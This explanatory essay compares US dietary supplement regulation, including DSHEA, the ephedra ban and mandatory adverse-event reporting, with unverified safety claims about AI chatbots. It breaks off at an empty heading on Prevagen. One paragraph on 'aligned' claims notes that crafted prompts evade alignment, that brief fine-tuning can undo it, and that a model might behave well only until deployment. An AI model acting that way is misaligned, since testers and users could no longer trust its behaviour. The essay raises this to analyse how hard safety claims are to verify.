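# Unverified Safety Claims in AI Marketing and the Lessons of Supplement Regulation

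## What sellers of supplements and AI must show, before and after sale

In the United States, companies can sell dietary supplements and AI chatbots without first convincing a public authority that the products are safe. Dietary supplements are products that people swallow to add something to their diet, such as vitamins, minerals, herbs or amino acids. Chatbots are computer programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Sellers of both advertise with safety claims, which are statements to buyers or the public that a product is safe, unbiased, aligned or well controlled. An "aligned" AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. If the government examines the evidence behind a safety claim, it usually does so after sales have begun.

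Companies have sold supplements on these terms since 1994. Richardson, Akkas and Cadwallader (2022), in *What Should Dietary Supplement Oversight Look Like in the US?*, put the market at 4,000 products worth $4 billion in that year, and at as many as 80,000 products worth more than $40 billion by the time they wrote. Commercial chatbots are only a few years old, so the supplement industry has a much longer record of what happens when companies make claims before anyone checks them.

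### What Congress changed in 1994

The law behind that record is the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act (DSHEA), which is easiest to understand by comparison with the rules for drug makers. A new drug must pass premarket review, a check by a public authority before sale. Its maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that the drug is safe and that it works.

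Before DSHEA, supplements sold with drug claims were formally subject to the same test. *Deregulation and the Administrative Role* (Gilhooley, 2001) distinguishes drug claims from claims about nutritional effects. A seller could advertise that calcium builds strong bones, because that is a nutritional effect of the kind foods have. A seller who promised that a pill would cause weight loss by blocking starch absorption was making a drug claim and needed approval. Some ingredients also needed approval as food additives.

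In practice the FDA rarely pressed the point, and it lost when it overreached. One court used the phrase "Alice-in-Wonderland" to describe the agency's theory that putting black currant oil into a gelatin capsule made the oil a food additive. The agency's attitude changed after reports linked L-tryptophan, an amino acid supplement, to 38 deaths and 1,500 other cases of harm. In 1993 the FDA published a task force's recommendations, which included setting safe levels for vitamins and minerals and regulating amino acids as drugs. The industry and its customers lobbied hard. Noah (2005), in *Foreword*, cites a report that many members of Congress had received more mail and calls about supplements than about health care reform, abortion or the deficit. Congress passed DSHEA within about a year.

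The act made supplements a subcategory of food and removed them from food additive review. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements* explains that the agency has no authority to approve supplements before sale, and that a firm generally does not have to give the agency its safety evidence before or after sale. FDA official Cara Welch has said that most products can lawfully reach the market "without FDA even knowing".

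New ingredients are the exception. If nobody sold an ingredient in the United States before October 15, 1994, the seller must usually notify the FDA 75 days before selling it and explain why it expects the product to be safe. The seller doesn't need the FDA's approval, and Noah points out that an agency unhappy with the notice can stop the sale only by starting formal enforcement. Many sellers skip the notice by declaring an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" on their own authority, which Richardson and colleagues trace to an exemption that Congress wrote for food. By September 2016, the FDA had counted just over 900 notices, far fewer than it expected.

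DSHEA also lets supplement labels carry structure/function claims, which are claims about how the body works, without approval. Noah gives the example of St. John's wort, a herb whose label may state that it "promotes mental well-being" but not that it relieves clinical depression. Shoppers may not notice the difference. The seller must have evidence that the claim is true but does not have to submit it. The seller must also print a fixed disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any ...".

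Even the disclaimer requirement is only lightly enforced. An FDA regulation requires the disclaimer on every label panel that carries such a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), FDA conceded that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced the every-panel rule and said it would not enforce it while considering whether to drop it. Labels must still carry the disclaimer, with a symbol linking it to each claim. The industry's main trade group, CRN (2026), petitioned in May 2026 for a quick change to the rule.

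The burden of proof matters most for safety. Under federal law (text published by the GPO), a supplement is unlawful if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label recommends, or in the ordinary way if the label recommends nothing. The government must prove every element, and the court decides the question without deferring to the agency. A supplement can therefore stay on the market when safety data is missing, though a drug could not be sold without it. The FDA took seven years, for example, to ban the stimulant ephedra.

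Some lawyers think critics make too much of this. Noah summarizes the argument of Peter Barton Hutt, a food and drug lawyer, that "significant or unreasonable risk" is a flexible standard that gives the FDA real power. Hutt also argues that the government can immediately ban a product that poses an imminent hazard, and that the notice for new ingredients goes beyond anything Congress asks of ordinary food. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* reports that Hutt also says the government bears the same burden of proof for conventional food.

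Hutt is right about food, but people take St. John's wort for its supposed health effects, and an agency's legal power is limited by the evidence it can bring to court. Richardson and colleagues note that the FDA has no list of the products on sale, and they put the budget of the office that directs its supplement policy at about $10.8 million. The basic arrangement has also lasted. In *Mid-year 2026*, a trade-press survey of that year's state bills, lawsuits and federal initiatives, Sherman (2026) found that no single event had fundamentally changed supplement regulation.

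### Two agencies, and the evidence behind an advertisement

The FDA shares the work with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising of nearly everything. By agreement, the FDA leads on labels, package inserts and point-of-sale material, and the FTC leads on advertising. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022 interprets "advertising" broadly enough to include press interviews, social media posts and conference talks.

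Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws unfair or deceptive acts and practices (FTC, 1983). In the FTC's wording for food advertising, an advertisement breaks the law if it contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it bears on their choices. The legal text *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* adds that the FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety. A seller who advertises a product as "safe" will therefore find it hard to argue that the claim had no bearing on consumers' choices.

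The main tool is substantiation, the evidence that a seller must have for an advertising claim before making it. Under a policy statement that still governs (FTC, 1984), every objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one deceives buyers even if the claim later turns out to be true. Evidence that arrives afterwards may persuade the commission to drop a case or narrow an order, but it does not excuse the original advertisement. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. In general, how much evidence is enough depends on the product, the type of claim, the cost of getting the evidence, the benefit if the claim is true, the damage if it is false, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

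Sellers must support health and safety claims with "competent and reliable scientific evidence". For health benefits, the FTC generally takes this to mean randomized controlled trials in humans. It also sets a higher standard for claims that buyers would struggle to assess themselves. *Misguided*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, objects that the FTC's 2022 guidance tries to raise the standard after several courts had refused to. The guidance does not have the force of law. The two sides disagree about how much evidence a seller needs, but neither disputes that it needs some.

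A disclaimer that satisfies DSHEA may not protect an advertiser under the FTC's guidance. In one of the guidance's examples, a smartphone app's description promises to clear acne with flashing lights, then states in equally large print that the app is for entertainment only. FTC staff consider this disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim. They also consider the qualifiers "may" and "helps" inadequate.

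Buyers never see the evidence behind a seller's claims, which is a weakness of substantiation from their point of view. The FTC used to publicly demand evidence from whole industries at once. It stopped making these demands in 1984 because it found them costly and unproductive, and it now asks individual companies in private.

Puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, falls outside the doctrine. The advertisers' association ANA (2024) describes it as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure, and warns that a phrase may be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, doubts the usual justification that consumers disregard puffery, which judges assert mostly without evidence about what consumers do. Tushnet would base the puffery exemption on a question judges are qualified to decide, namely whether a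 court could ever determine if the claim is true.

### What a chatbot's developer must prove

A developer in the United States can sell a general-purpose chatbot without first proving anything to a federal authority, because no statute requires premarket review. The closest thing to a federal duty was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government but did not require approval. The order ended on January 20, 2025.

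Software marketed to diagnose or treat a disease can count as a medical device, but an app marketed only for healthy living may instead count as a "general wellness product".

After the sale, the FTC Act applies to chatbots as it does to other consumer products. State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws, and injured users can sue for negligence or product defects. A few states have added rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to publish a safety framework containing their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.

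A supplement maker has more standing federal duties than a chatbot developer. It must register its facility with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and list its ingredients. It must also forward reports of serious adverse events, which are deaths, hospital stays and similar harms that follow use of the product, whether or not the product caused them. A chatbot developer has no general federal equivalent of any of these duties.

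It is also unclear whether the FTC will use its general powers to test safety claims. The policy statement on AI it proposed in July 2026 addresses a different concern. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the statement's central warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, explains the FTC's reasoning that companies market chatbots as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answer available, and any undisclosed shaping of the answer deceives them. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court precedent on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*,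 urged the commission to withdraw it and return to protecting consumers. The proposal would do little to make companies support their safety claims with evidence. Read broadly, it could also make some safety work a legal risk, because training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is a way of steering it.

### Five kinds of AI safety claim

AI safety claims differ widely in the evidence needed to support them. The table sorts them into five kinds, with an example of each from the public announcements of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

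| Kind of claim | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | "98% accurate" | OpenAI, October 2025: less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias |
| Absence | "no bias" | OpenAI, January 2026: advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers |
| Fitness for a group | "safe for teens" | Meta, October 2025: AI responses to teenagers should stay within the bounds of a PG-13 film |
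| Disposition | "aligned" | Anthropic, September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 is "our most aligned frontier model yet" |
| Process | "we follow our framework" | Google, November 2025: in-house tests of Gemini 3 covered the critical domains of its Frontier Safety Framework |

A measured rate is the easiest to check, provided the developer discloses what it counted, most importantly the denominator. Suppose that one ChatGPT response in a thousand touches on politics, and that one in ten of those is slanted. The rate over all responses is then 0.01%, but a user who asks about politics gets a slanted answer 10% of the time. Sample size matters too. If a tester reads *n* independent answers and finds no slanted ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes around 30,000 answers with none slanted. The developer also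 has to explain who or what judged the answers, and how often that judge was wrong.

A claim that something is absent is harder to prove, because a single counterexample would refute it and no number of tests can rule one out. To check a claim that advertising doesn't influence a chatbot's answers, a tester could ask the same questions with and without a paying advertiser involved and compare the answers. An outsider with access to the system's design could also check whether any information about advertisers reaches the model. A claim of "no bias" without further detail is even harder to test, because the seller has not specified bias against whom, by what measure, or how small a difference counts as none.

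A company that says its product is suitable for a group needs evidence from that group. The FTC's health guidance already contains most of the requirements: subjects who resemble the intended customers, and studies large and long enough to detect side effects. A company offering a chatbot for teenagers needs to test it in long conversations as well as on single questions, have actual teenagers try to get around its limits, and measure how often its method for telling a fifteen-year-old from an adult is wrong. "Should" and "designed to" describe an intention, but a parent who sees them in an announcement about teen safety may well read them as a claim about results, and the FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it leaves.

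A disposition is the hardest of the five. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) explains why by describing the most common alignment method. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns from the rankings to score new answers, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high scores. The people may be inconsistent, the scoring model may generalize wrongly, and nobody can list every harmful thing a general-purpose model can do. Developers look for the gaps by red teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior, but they can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Specially written prompts still get past the model's alignment, and one experiment cited in the paper undid a model's alignment by training it further on fewer than 100 examples. A model that behaves well only until deployment would also pass the tests.

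Methods have advanced since that paper, which cites evidence that filters on inputs and outputs make attacks harder. But the sampling problem exists with any method. A developer can honestly support only a narrower claim about how often the model misbehaved in particular scenarios, with testers putting in a particular amount of effort.

The two legal doctrines also point in different directions on "Our most aligned frontier model yet." The FTC demands more evidence when buyers cannot assess a claim, and they cannot assess this one. Yet on Tushnet's view of puffery, a claim that no court could evaluate should escape liability. Publishing test scores next to the phrase makes it look more like an objective claim and so increases the company's legal risk, which gives companies a bad incentive to publish the phrase alone.

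A process claim needs records: the framework, the dates and results of the tests, who reviewed them, and what happened after a bad result. An outsider with access to the files could verify all of it. But the claim can be true even when the product is unsafe, just as a supplement factory can follow good manufacturing practice while bottling a harmful herb.

### Why buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge the color of a shirt before paying and the taste of a soup after eating it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni named a third class, "credence" qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. Car repair is a standard example because the driver can tell that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed the new part.

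Buyers can't easily judge whether a supplement works or what it contains. Someone who takes a pill for tiredness and feels better may owe it to the pill, a placebo effect or a good week. On contents, Traver's *Dietary Suspects* contrasts rotten produce, which anyone can spot, with poisoned Tylenol, which nobody can. It also describes the American swimmer Jessica Hardy, who researched an amino acid supplement, asked the manufacturer about its purity and consulted professionals before taking it. She then failed a drug test for clenbuterol, which Traver traces to contamination of the product, and missed the 2008 Olympics. Most buyers check far less than Hardy did, partly because they assume the FDA has already checked the product. Traver cites research in which both consumers and physicians often believed that supplements are approved for safety.

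Users can catch some chatbot errors by looking up a date or running a piece of code, but safety claims mostly concern things that no single user sees. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would need more than eight years to collect the 30,000 answers from the calculation above, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. Bias usually becomes visible only through comparison, and a job applicant whom an AI tool rejects cannot see how it would have scored the same résumé under another name. A user could see years of good behavior from an aligned model, but also from a badly aligned one that never encountered the wrong situation. Users also cannot see the developer's process, because it happens inside the company.

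In both markets, specialists can test products better than buyers can. A laboratory can assay a pill to establish what is in that bottle. A research group can send a chatbot thousands of prompts, but these only sample what the model might do, and the group usually lacks access to the developer's own records. Until somebody does this work and publishes it, a careful seller has no good way to stand out from a careless one. Traver describes the result for supplements, where honest manufacturers suffer reputational damage from their competitors' contaminated products.

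## Ephedra and the reporting law that followed

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is an herb that contains ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate much as adrenaline does. American companies sold it mainly for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse, 2003), testimony to a House subcommittee, cites an industry estimate that Americans took as many as 3 billion servings a year. The FDA banned ephedra in 2004, more than ten years after first warning the public about it. It was the first supplement ingredient the agency had banned.

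Much of the delay came from DSHEA, which puts the burden of proof on the government. The FDA had many complaints but few facts about most of them, and one large seller withheld thousands more. In 2006 Congress responded by requiring companies to pass on reports of serious harm to the FDA.

### From the first warning to a partial retreat

The FDA set up its reporting system for supplements in 1993. That July it issued its first warning about ephedra, after users had reported problems including high blood pressure, psychosis and stroke. Agreeing on further action proved much harder, judging by the chronology in *Adverse Event Reporting For Dietary Supplements* (2001), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. In October 1995 a working group of outside experts and industry and consumer representatives agreed that ephedra might cause serious harm, but could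 not agree on a dose limit or a warning. In August 1996 a larger committee also failed to reach a consensus, with half its members believing that no dose was safe.

The FDA proposed a rule anyway in June 1997. It would limit ephedrine and related compounds to less than 8 milligrams per serving and less than 24 milligrams per day of recommended use. Sellers would have to label products with an instruction to stop after seven days. The rule would also bar them from adding caffeine or other stimulants and from promising weight loss, since losing weight takes longer than the seven days allowed.

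Supporters of ephedra objected that the FDA already let drug companies sell synthetic ephedrine without a prescription as an asthma treatment, at up to 25 milligrams per dose and 150 milligrams a day. Thousands of people wrote to ask the agency not to be stricter with supplements than with those drugs. The FDA eventually answered in its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) that brief use against a disease can bring a benefit that outweighs the risk, and that it knew of no comparable use for the supplements.

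The proposal's main weakness was the evidence for its limits on dose and duration. In July 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had based these limits solely on poorly documented reports and had not shown that ephedra caused the harms in those reports. GAO still thought the number of reports justified the FDA's concern, and it recommended collecting more data.

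In April 2000 the FDA withdrew the dose limits, the seven-day limit and the restrictions on claims. Crosse notes that only weeks earlier the agency had concluded that ephedra was a "significant public health hazard". By then it had received 1,173 reports about products that contained ephedra or seemed to, roughly half of all its supplement reports, but it still could not prove what dose was too high.

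### The complaints Metabolife kept

Metabolife International, a San Diego company, sold Metabolife 356, a weight-loss product that combined ephedra with caffeine, and printed a free telephone number on the bottles. According to Natural Products Insider's *FDA, Metabolife at Odds Over Ephedra AERs*, customers made 400,000 calls between 1997 and 2000. About 13,000 of the calls concerned health, including 100 to 200 about cases that required hospital care. Metabolife denied that its product had caused any of them. The FDA complained that it had been trying to get records of such calls from the industry since 1997 and that Metabolife had resisted throughout.

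No law required the company to hand over the records, but lying to the FDA about them was a crime. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2008), Metabolife and its founder, Michael Ellis, wrote to the agency in April 1998 and February 1999 that no consumer had ever notified the company of serious harm to health. At the time, the FDA was deciding what to do with its proposed rule. Ellis pleaded guilty to making false statements, and in June 2008 a judge sentenced him to six months in custody and a $20,000 fine.

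Metabolife gave up its records in 2002, and GAO reviewed them. GAO found 14,684 records of calls from May 1997 to July 2002 that mentioned at least one adverse event. That was more than six times the 2,277 ephedra reports that the FDA had collected from all sources in ten years. GAO counted 92 serious events, which California Healthline's *Consumer Complaints About Safety of Ephedra Do Not Prove Health Risks* breaks down into 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths. Metabolife's own consultants had reached a similar count. More than a third of the serious cases involved people who reported being under 30. Where the record included the dose or the length of use, most of these people had followed the label. This mattered legally because products are judged under DSHEA by their recommended use.

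The records were poor evidence in other ways. GAO's review of the calls, *Dietary Supplements* (2003), notes that a single word was sometimes the only sign of an adverse event. GAO concluded that such reports can point to a problem worth investigating but generally cannot establish that the product caused it. Even so, the FDA could have used them in 1998, when it was struggling to get medical details from the few people who had contacted it. The records covered thousands more people, whom it might still have been able to reach.

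### What it took to prove "unreasonable risk"

In early 2003 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an evidence review commissioned by the National Institutes of Health. RAND searched the reports of harm for "sentinel events", which had to meet three criteria: the event was documented, the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine within the previous 24 hours, and other explanations had been investigated and excluded with reasonable certainty. For one kind of stroke, for example, that meant checking the patient for a clotting disorder and inflamed blood vessels. For most of Metabolife's cases, RAND assumed that the 24-hour criterion was met.

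Only 21 cases passed. They included strokes, heart attacks and deaths, and RAND thought they justified further research into whether ephedra was the cause, but did not conclude that it was. RAND also reviewed the clinical trials, in which people who took ephedra or ephedrine had more palpitations, psychiatric symptoms and stomach trouble. There was limited evidence of short-term weight loss, and nobody had run a trial of herbal ephedra for athletic performance.

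The FDA published its ephedra ban on February 11, 2004, without waiting for more research, and the ban took effect that April. The agency relied only on the word "unreasonable" in DSHEA's test of "significant or unreasonable risk". It interpreted a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the product's benefits, so even a fairly small risk of serious harm can be enough when the benefit is trivial. The agency did not have to prove that ephedra had injured any particular person, but it did need some evidence of risk, and it accepted that isolated reports of harm might not be sufficient by themselves.

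Pharmacological studies had shown that ephedra raises blood pressure and heart rate, and sustained high blood pressure leads to strokes and heart attacks. The reports described these same kinds of harm. The FDA found that ephedra also produced modest, short-term weight loss, but too little to improve the health problems that come with being overweight. It therefore banned ephedra supplements at every dose.

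Nutraceutical Corporation, a Utah company, challenged the ban in court. It argued that the FDA had no proof of danger at 10 milligrams a day or less, the dose recommended on the company's label. The agency had no clinical trials of such low doses. DSHEA does not require sellers to run trials, and the FDA thought it would be unethical to sponsor one after so many reports of deaths and injuries. Instead, it had commissioned an indirect argument from the scientist Mario Inchiosa.

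The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach* describes how Inchiosa estimated what dose of ephedra might be dangerous. Inchiosa started from a study in which small amounts of adrenaline, infused into a vein, raised people's heart rate and blood pressure. The body fully absorbs ephedrine taken by mouth, so a swallowed dose is comparable with an infused one. Inchiosa corrected for adrenaline's greater strength, widened the margins of error to avoid overstating the danger, and found that 9 milligrams of ephedra's stimulants a day might be dangerous.

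Tena Campbell, a federal judge in Salt Lake City, rejected this argument in April 2005. In her view, DSHEA does not call for weighing risks against benefits, and doing so would push companies into proving that their products work. She also found Inchiosa's calculation too hypothetical. She concluded that the FDA could not meet its burden by saying it knew of no safe dose, because that treated a lack of evidence as proof.

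The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision on August 17, 2006. It held that "unreasonable" requires comparing risks with benefits, and that the burden of proof had stayed with the government because the FDA had itself gathered the data on both. The court also accepted the low-dose evidence as enough to show, on balance, that ephedra posed an unreasonable risk at any dose. By then the record held about 19,000 reports of harm, most of which must have come from outside the FDA's own system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007, nearly fourteen years after the first warning.

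The Tenth Circuit and another appeals court held that DSHEA's rule against deferring to the FDA does not apply to challenges to a ban the agency makes by regulation. Judges give the agency the usual deference in those cases, so the government's burden is lighter than the act's text suggests.

The industry feared that the FDA would use its court victory to ban more supplements. In SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling*, Nutraceutical's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, worried that the agency could now remove any company it disliked. Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007) reports that Emord and the trade groups expected to keep fighting the risk-benefit test in future cases. But when GAO looked again in 2013, ephedra was still the only supplement ingredient the FDA had ever banned.

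Others had moved faster than the FDA. By July 2003, Illinois had banned ephedra, the National Football League and the International Olympic Committee had barred their athletes from using it, and General Nutrition Centers, the country's largest specialty supplement retailer, had stopped selling it.

### What companies have had to report since 2007

President Bush signed the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act in December 2006, and its reporting rules took effect a year later. They apply to the manufacturer, packer, distributor or retailer whose name is on the label. When that company learns of a serious adverse event, it has 15 business days to report it to the FDA and must enclose a copy of the label. If it receives new medical information within the following year, it must report that within 15 business days too.

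Food Safety Magazine's *Dietary Supplements* (2008), an article by two FDA officials, gives the legal definition of "serious". It covers deaths, life-threatening experiences, hospital stays, lasting or significant disability, birth defects, and any event that needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. A headache or an upset stomach does not count. The company must still keep records of milder complaints for six years and let inspectors see them. It must also print a US address or telephone number on the label so that customers can complain.

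A report requires only an identifiable patient, the person who told the company, the company's own contact details, the suspect product, and a description of the event. The company does not have to believe that its product caused the event. Sending the report does not count as admitting that it did, which removes a reason for the company's lawyers to hold reports back.

Under these rules Metabolife would have had to send the FDA its 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths, plus any other cases that led to hospital care. It could have kept the other 14,000 or so records in its files, where an inspector might have found them. The law also lets a company wait for complaints, so a seller that receives none has nothing to report. Lawmakers have to decide how much to require of AI developers that receive no complaints.

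The law increased the number of reports from companies. FDA officials told the Inspector General in 2001 that they had received fewer than ten from manufacturers since 1993. GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (2013) counts 689 mandatory reports in 2008 and 2,040 in 2011. Voluntary reports, mostly from consumers and doctors, averaged 461 a year and hardly changed. From 2008 to 2011 the FDA received 6,307 reports, of which 1,836 involved a hospital stay and 92 a death.

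FDA officials told GAO that the growth came from enforcement and fear of lawsuits, but enforcement over reporting violations between 2008 and September 2012 amounted to three warning letters, one injunction and 15 refused imports. Customers were suing the makers of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement linked to serious liver damage, and used reports of harm as evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court let investors sue a drug company that had not disclosed adverse events. Compliance was still patchy. In a 2012 check of 127 weight-loss and immune-support supplements, the Inspector General found that one in five had no contact details for reporting a problem.

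### How much harm goes unreported

Nobody knows what share of the cases of harm from supplements reaches the FDA, because the total is unknown. Critics most often quote the figure "less than 1 percent", which the Inspector General took in 2001 from a study that the FDA had commissioned. The Inspector General was also concerned that the FDA received only 2,547 reports from 1994 through 1999, while more than 100 million Americans were taking supplements. In 1999 alone, poison control centers, which advise callers on possible poisonings, logged 13,000 reports about supplements, and the FDA received 460. *Comments on HHS OIG Study of Adverse Event Reporting for Dietary Supplements* (2000), by the consumer group Public Citizen, makes the same comparison, with 35,400 poison-center reports over the six years.

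The trade group CRN has attacked the 1 percent figure, and it is right about the figure's origin. Nutraceuticals World reports that the study's author had no measurements for supplements. The author observed that probably no more than 1 percent of drug and vaccine reactions are reported, except when they are severe and obvious, and assumed that the rate for supplements would be no higher. The estimate also predates the 2006 law. The Inspector General applied the figure to all events associated with supplements, although the original study referred to serious events that supplements had caused.

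CRN also argues that the FDA receives few reports because supplements are safe. It counts 4,194 serious reports about supplements from 2007 to 2010, compared with more than 471,000 about drugs and biologic products such as vaccines in 2010 alone. This argument is weaker. Vitamins are probably much safer than most prescription drugs, but the raw counts don't show how much safer, because doctors can't report a supplement they don't know a patient is taking. A patient on a prescription drug has a doctor who knows about it, but in one study that the Inspector General cites, seven in ten surgery patients who took herbal supplements did not tell their doctors when asked.

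*Serious Adverse Events Reported with Dietary Supplement Use in the United States* (2018) examines 41,121 adverse events that customers reported to two large sellers over two and a half years. Only 203 of them, about half a percent, were serious, and 69% of those involved weight-loss products. If both sellers reported only what the law requires, the FDA would learn of about one in 200 of their cases. The figure of "less than 1 percent of all adverse events" can therefore be accurate even when no company hides anything.

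The paper considers the share of reports that are serious to be low, but a low share is weak evidence of safety, because customers call about headaches far more often than about strokes, whatever they are taking. In Metabolife's records the share was about 0.6%, and the FDA still banned ephedra.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone deciding to send a report. In 2015 Andrew Geller of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues estimated from ten years of records at 63 emergency departments that about 23,000 Americans go to emergency departments each year because of supplements. The total includes small children who swallowed pills unsupervised and older people who choked on large ones. It excludes anyone whose doctor did not connect the illness with a supplement.

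Food Safety Magazine's *U.S. Physicians Urge Regulatory Reform of FDA Dietary Supplement Oversight* (2026) puts the FDA's total at 79,071 adverse event reports between 2004 and 2021. Richardson and colleagues cite a count of more than 15,000 for the first ten of those years. If the two counts follow the same rules, the remaining eight years averaged about 8,000 reports each. The magazine article also cites an estimate by Awortwe and colleagues that about 2% of supplement-related adverse events in the United States get reported. That estimate comes from a paper on interactions between herbs and drugs, so it is weak evidence about the whole supplement market.

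A reporting rate is the number of reports received divided by the number of events that happened, and only the number of reports is known. The FDA received 3,827 reports from 2008 through 2010, and the table shows that number divided by three possible counts of events over the same years.

| What counts as an event | Events, 2008–2010 | FDA reports as a share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports plus poison-center adverse events, assuming no overlap | 8,690 | 44% |
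| Emergency visits, at 23,000 a year | 69,000 | 5.5% |
| All poison-center calls about supplements | 145,775 | 2.6% |

The 44% is far too high, because it assumes that everyone who suffered harm contacted either the FDA or a poison center. The 2.6% is too low, because most of the 145,775 calls concerned overdoses or accidental ingestion, and only 4,863 were adverse events after using the product as directed. The 5.5% mixes two groups that only partly overlap, since many people in the FDA's reports never went to an emergency department. A true rate of 2% would mean about 191,000 adverse events in the three years, and a rate below 1% would mean more than 380,000. All of these figures are compatible with the same 3,827 reports, so a reporting rate means little unless its author says which events it covers.

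The FDA wanted the poison centers' data but could not afford it. According to GAO, the list price quoted in 2012 for four years of records, covering about 5,400 product codes, was almost $76 million. The association of poison centers offered to discount this to $800,000, which was still more than twice the FDA's 2011 budget for processing and monitoring supplement reports.

### Why reports cannot prove cause

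In 2001 the Inspector General's staff searched the FDA's public database of adverse events for "lettuce" and got four results, including two deaths. Lettuce was an ingredient in some herbal products, and the people who died had presumably taken one of them. Nothing in the database indicated that lettuce was an unlikely cause.

Some people who take supplements will fall ill for unrelated reasons. Suppose a million people take a harmless pill for a year, and people their age have strokes at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. About 100 of them will have a stroke anyway. If 2% of those cases are reported, the FDA receives two reports. If the pill instead doubles the risk, there will be about 200 strokes and four reports. But the FDA could also receive four reports about the harmless pill if a news story made people twice as likely to report. An investigator couldn't tell from the reports alone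 which had happened. They would also need to know how many people took the pill and how often similar people who didn't take it have strokes, and the FDA had no way of tracking how many people used a given supplement.

Missing details make the task harder. From 1994 through 1999, the FDA could not get medical records in 58% of the cases where it asked for them. It could not determine the ingredients of about a third of the products, partly because sellers did not have to register them. Manufacturers could also be hard to find. After two reports of comas, inspectors traced one company to a post office box whose owner had moved away, and the FDA found the company only after more reports and further investigation. Ten years later, a third of reports still lacked the person's age.

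A single good report can sometimes be strong evidence. If a user's palpitations stop when she quits the product and return when she takes it again, the product is a likely cause. Investigators can't repeat a stroke or a death that way. Contamination is easier to prove, because a laboratory can test the pills. One woman complained of nausea and an irregular heartbeat after taking a supplement that was supposed to contain plantain. The FDA found that it contained *Digitalis lanata*, a plant with powerful effects on the heart, and then found the same problem in other products. In spring 2008, a few months after mandatory reporting began, reports from companies and the public led the FDA to warn about supplements that turned out to contain dangerous amounts of selenium and chromium.

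Successes like these were rare in the system's early years. The Inspector General could document only 32 safety actions based on adverse event reports between January 1994 and June 2000, about half of them requests for voluntary recalls. The 2006 law brought in more reports, but FDA officials told GAO in 2013 that most reports still led to no action because they contained too little information to connect the product with the illness.

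### OxyElite Pro

Between May and September 2013, doctors in Hawaii saw seven patients with severe hepatitis or liver failure and no obvious cause. Severe liver failure is rare in otherwise healthy people, and in a small state the worst cases tend to reach the same specialists. The doctors noticed that all seven patients had taken OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss and muscle-building supplement from the Texas company USPlabs, and they notified the state health department on September 9.

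State and federal investigators then looked for more cases and asked each patient about everything they had taken. By October they had identified 29 patients in Hawaii. Twenty-four had used OxyElite Pro in the two months before they fell ill, and no other supplement or medicine was common to more than two of them. The CDC eventually counted 97 cases nationwide, including 47 hospitalizations, three liver transplants and one death. Some liver specialists later disputed the link, arguing that several of the Hawaii cases had other likely causes. But the investigators had far more information than the FDA had for most of its ephedra reports. For example, they could interview recent patients and use blood tests to rule out viral hepatitis.

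USPlabs had recently changed the formula to include aegeline, a compound found in the bael tree. The FDA considered aegeline a new ingredient and told the company in October that it had failed to give the required 75 days' notice. In November the agency invoked a recall power Congress had granted it in 2011, and USPlabs recalled the product. The first of the seven patients had sought care about six months earlier.

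## Prevagen and the evidence behind a memory claim

Unlike the ephedra and OxyElite Pro cases, which were about physical harm, the Prevagen dispute was about evidence. In January 2017 the FTC and New York's attorney general sued Quincy Bioscience of Madison, Wisconsin, for advertising that its supplement Prevagen improves memory. They had to show only that Quincy lacked substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold before it makes a claim. The same rule covers claims that a product is safe. Although the plaintiffs did not have to show that Prevagen had made anyone ill, it took almost eight years to get the memory claims off the market.

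### What Quincy advertised

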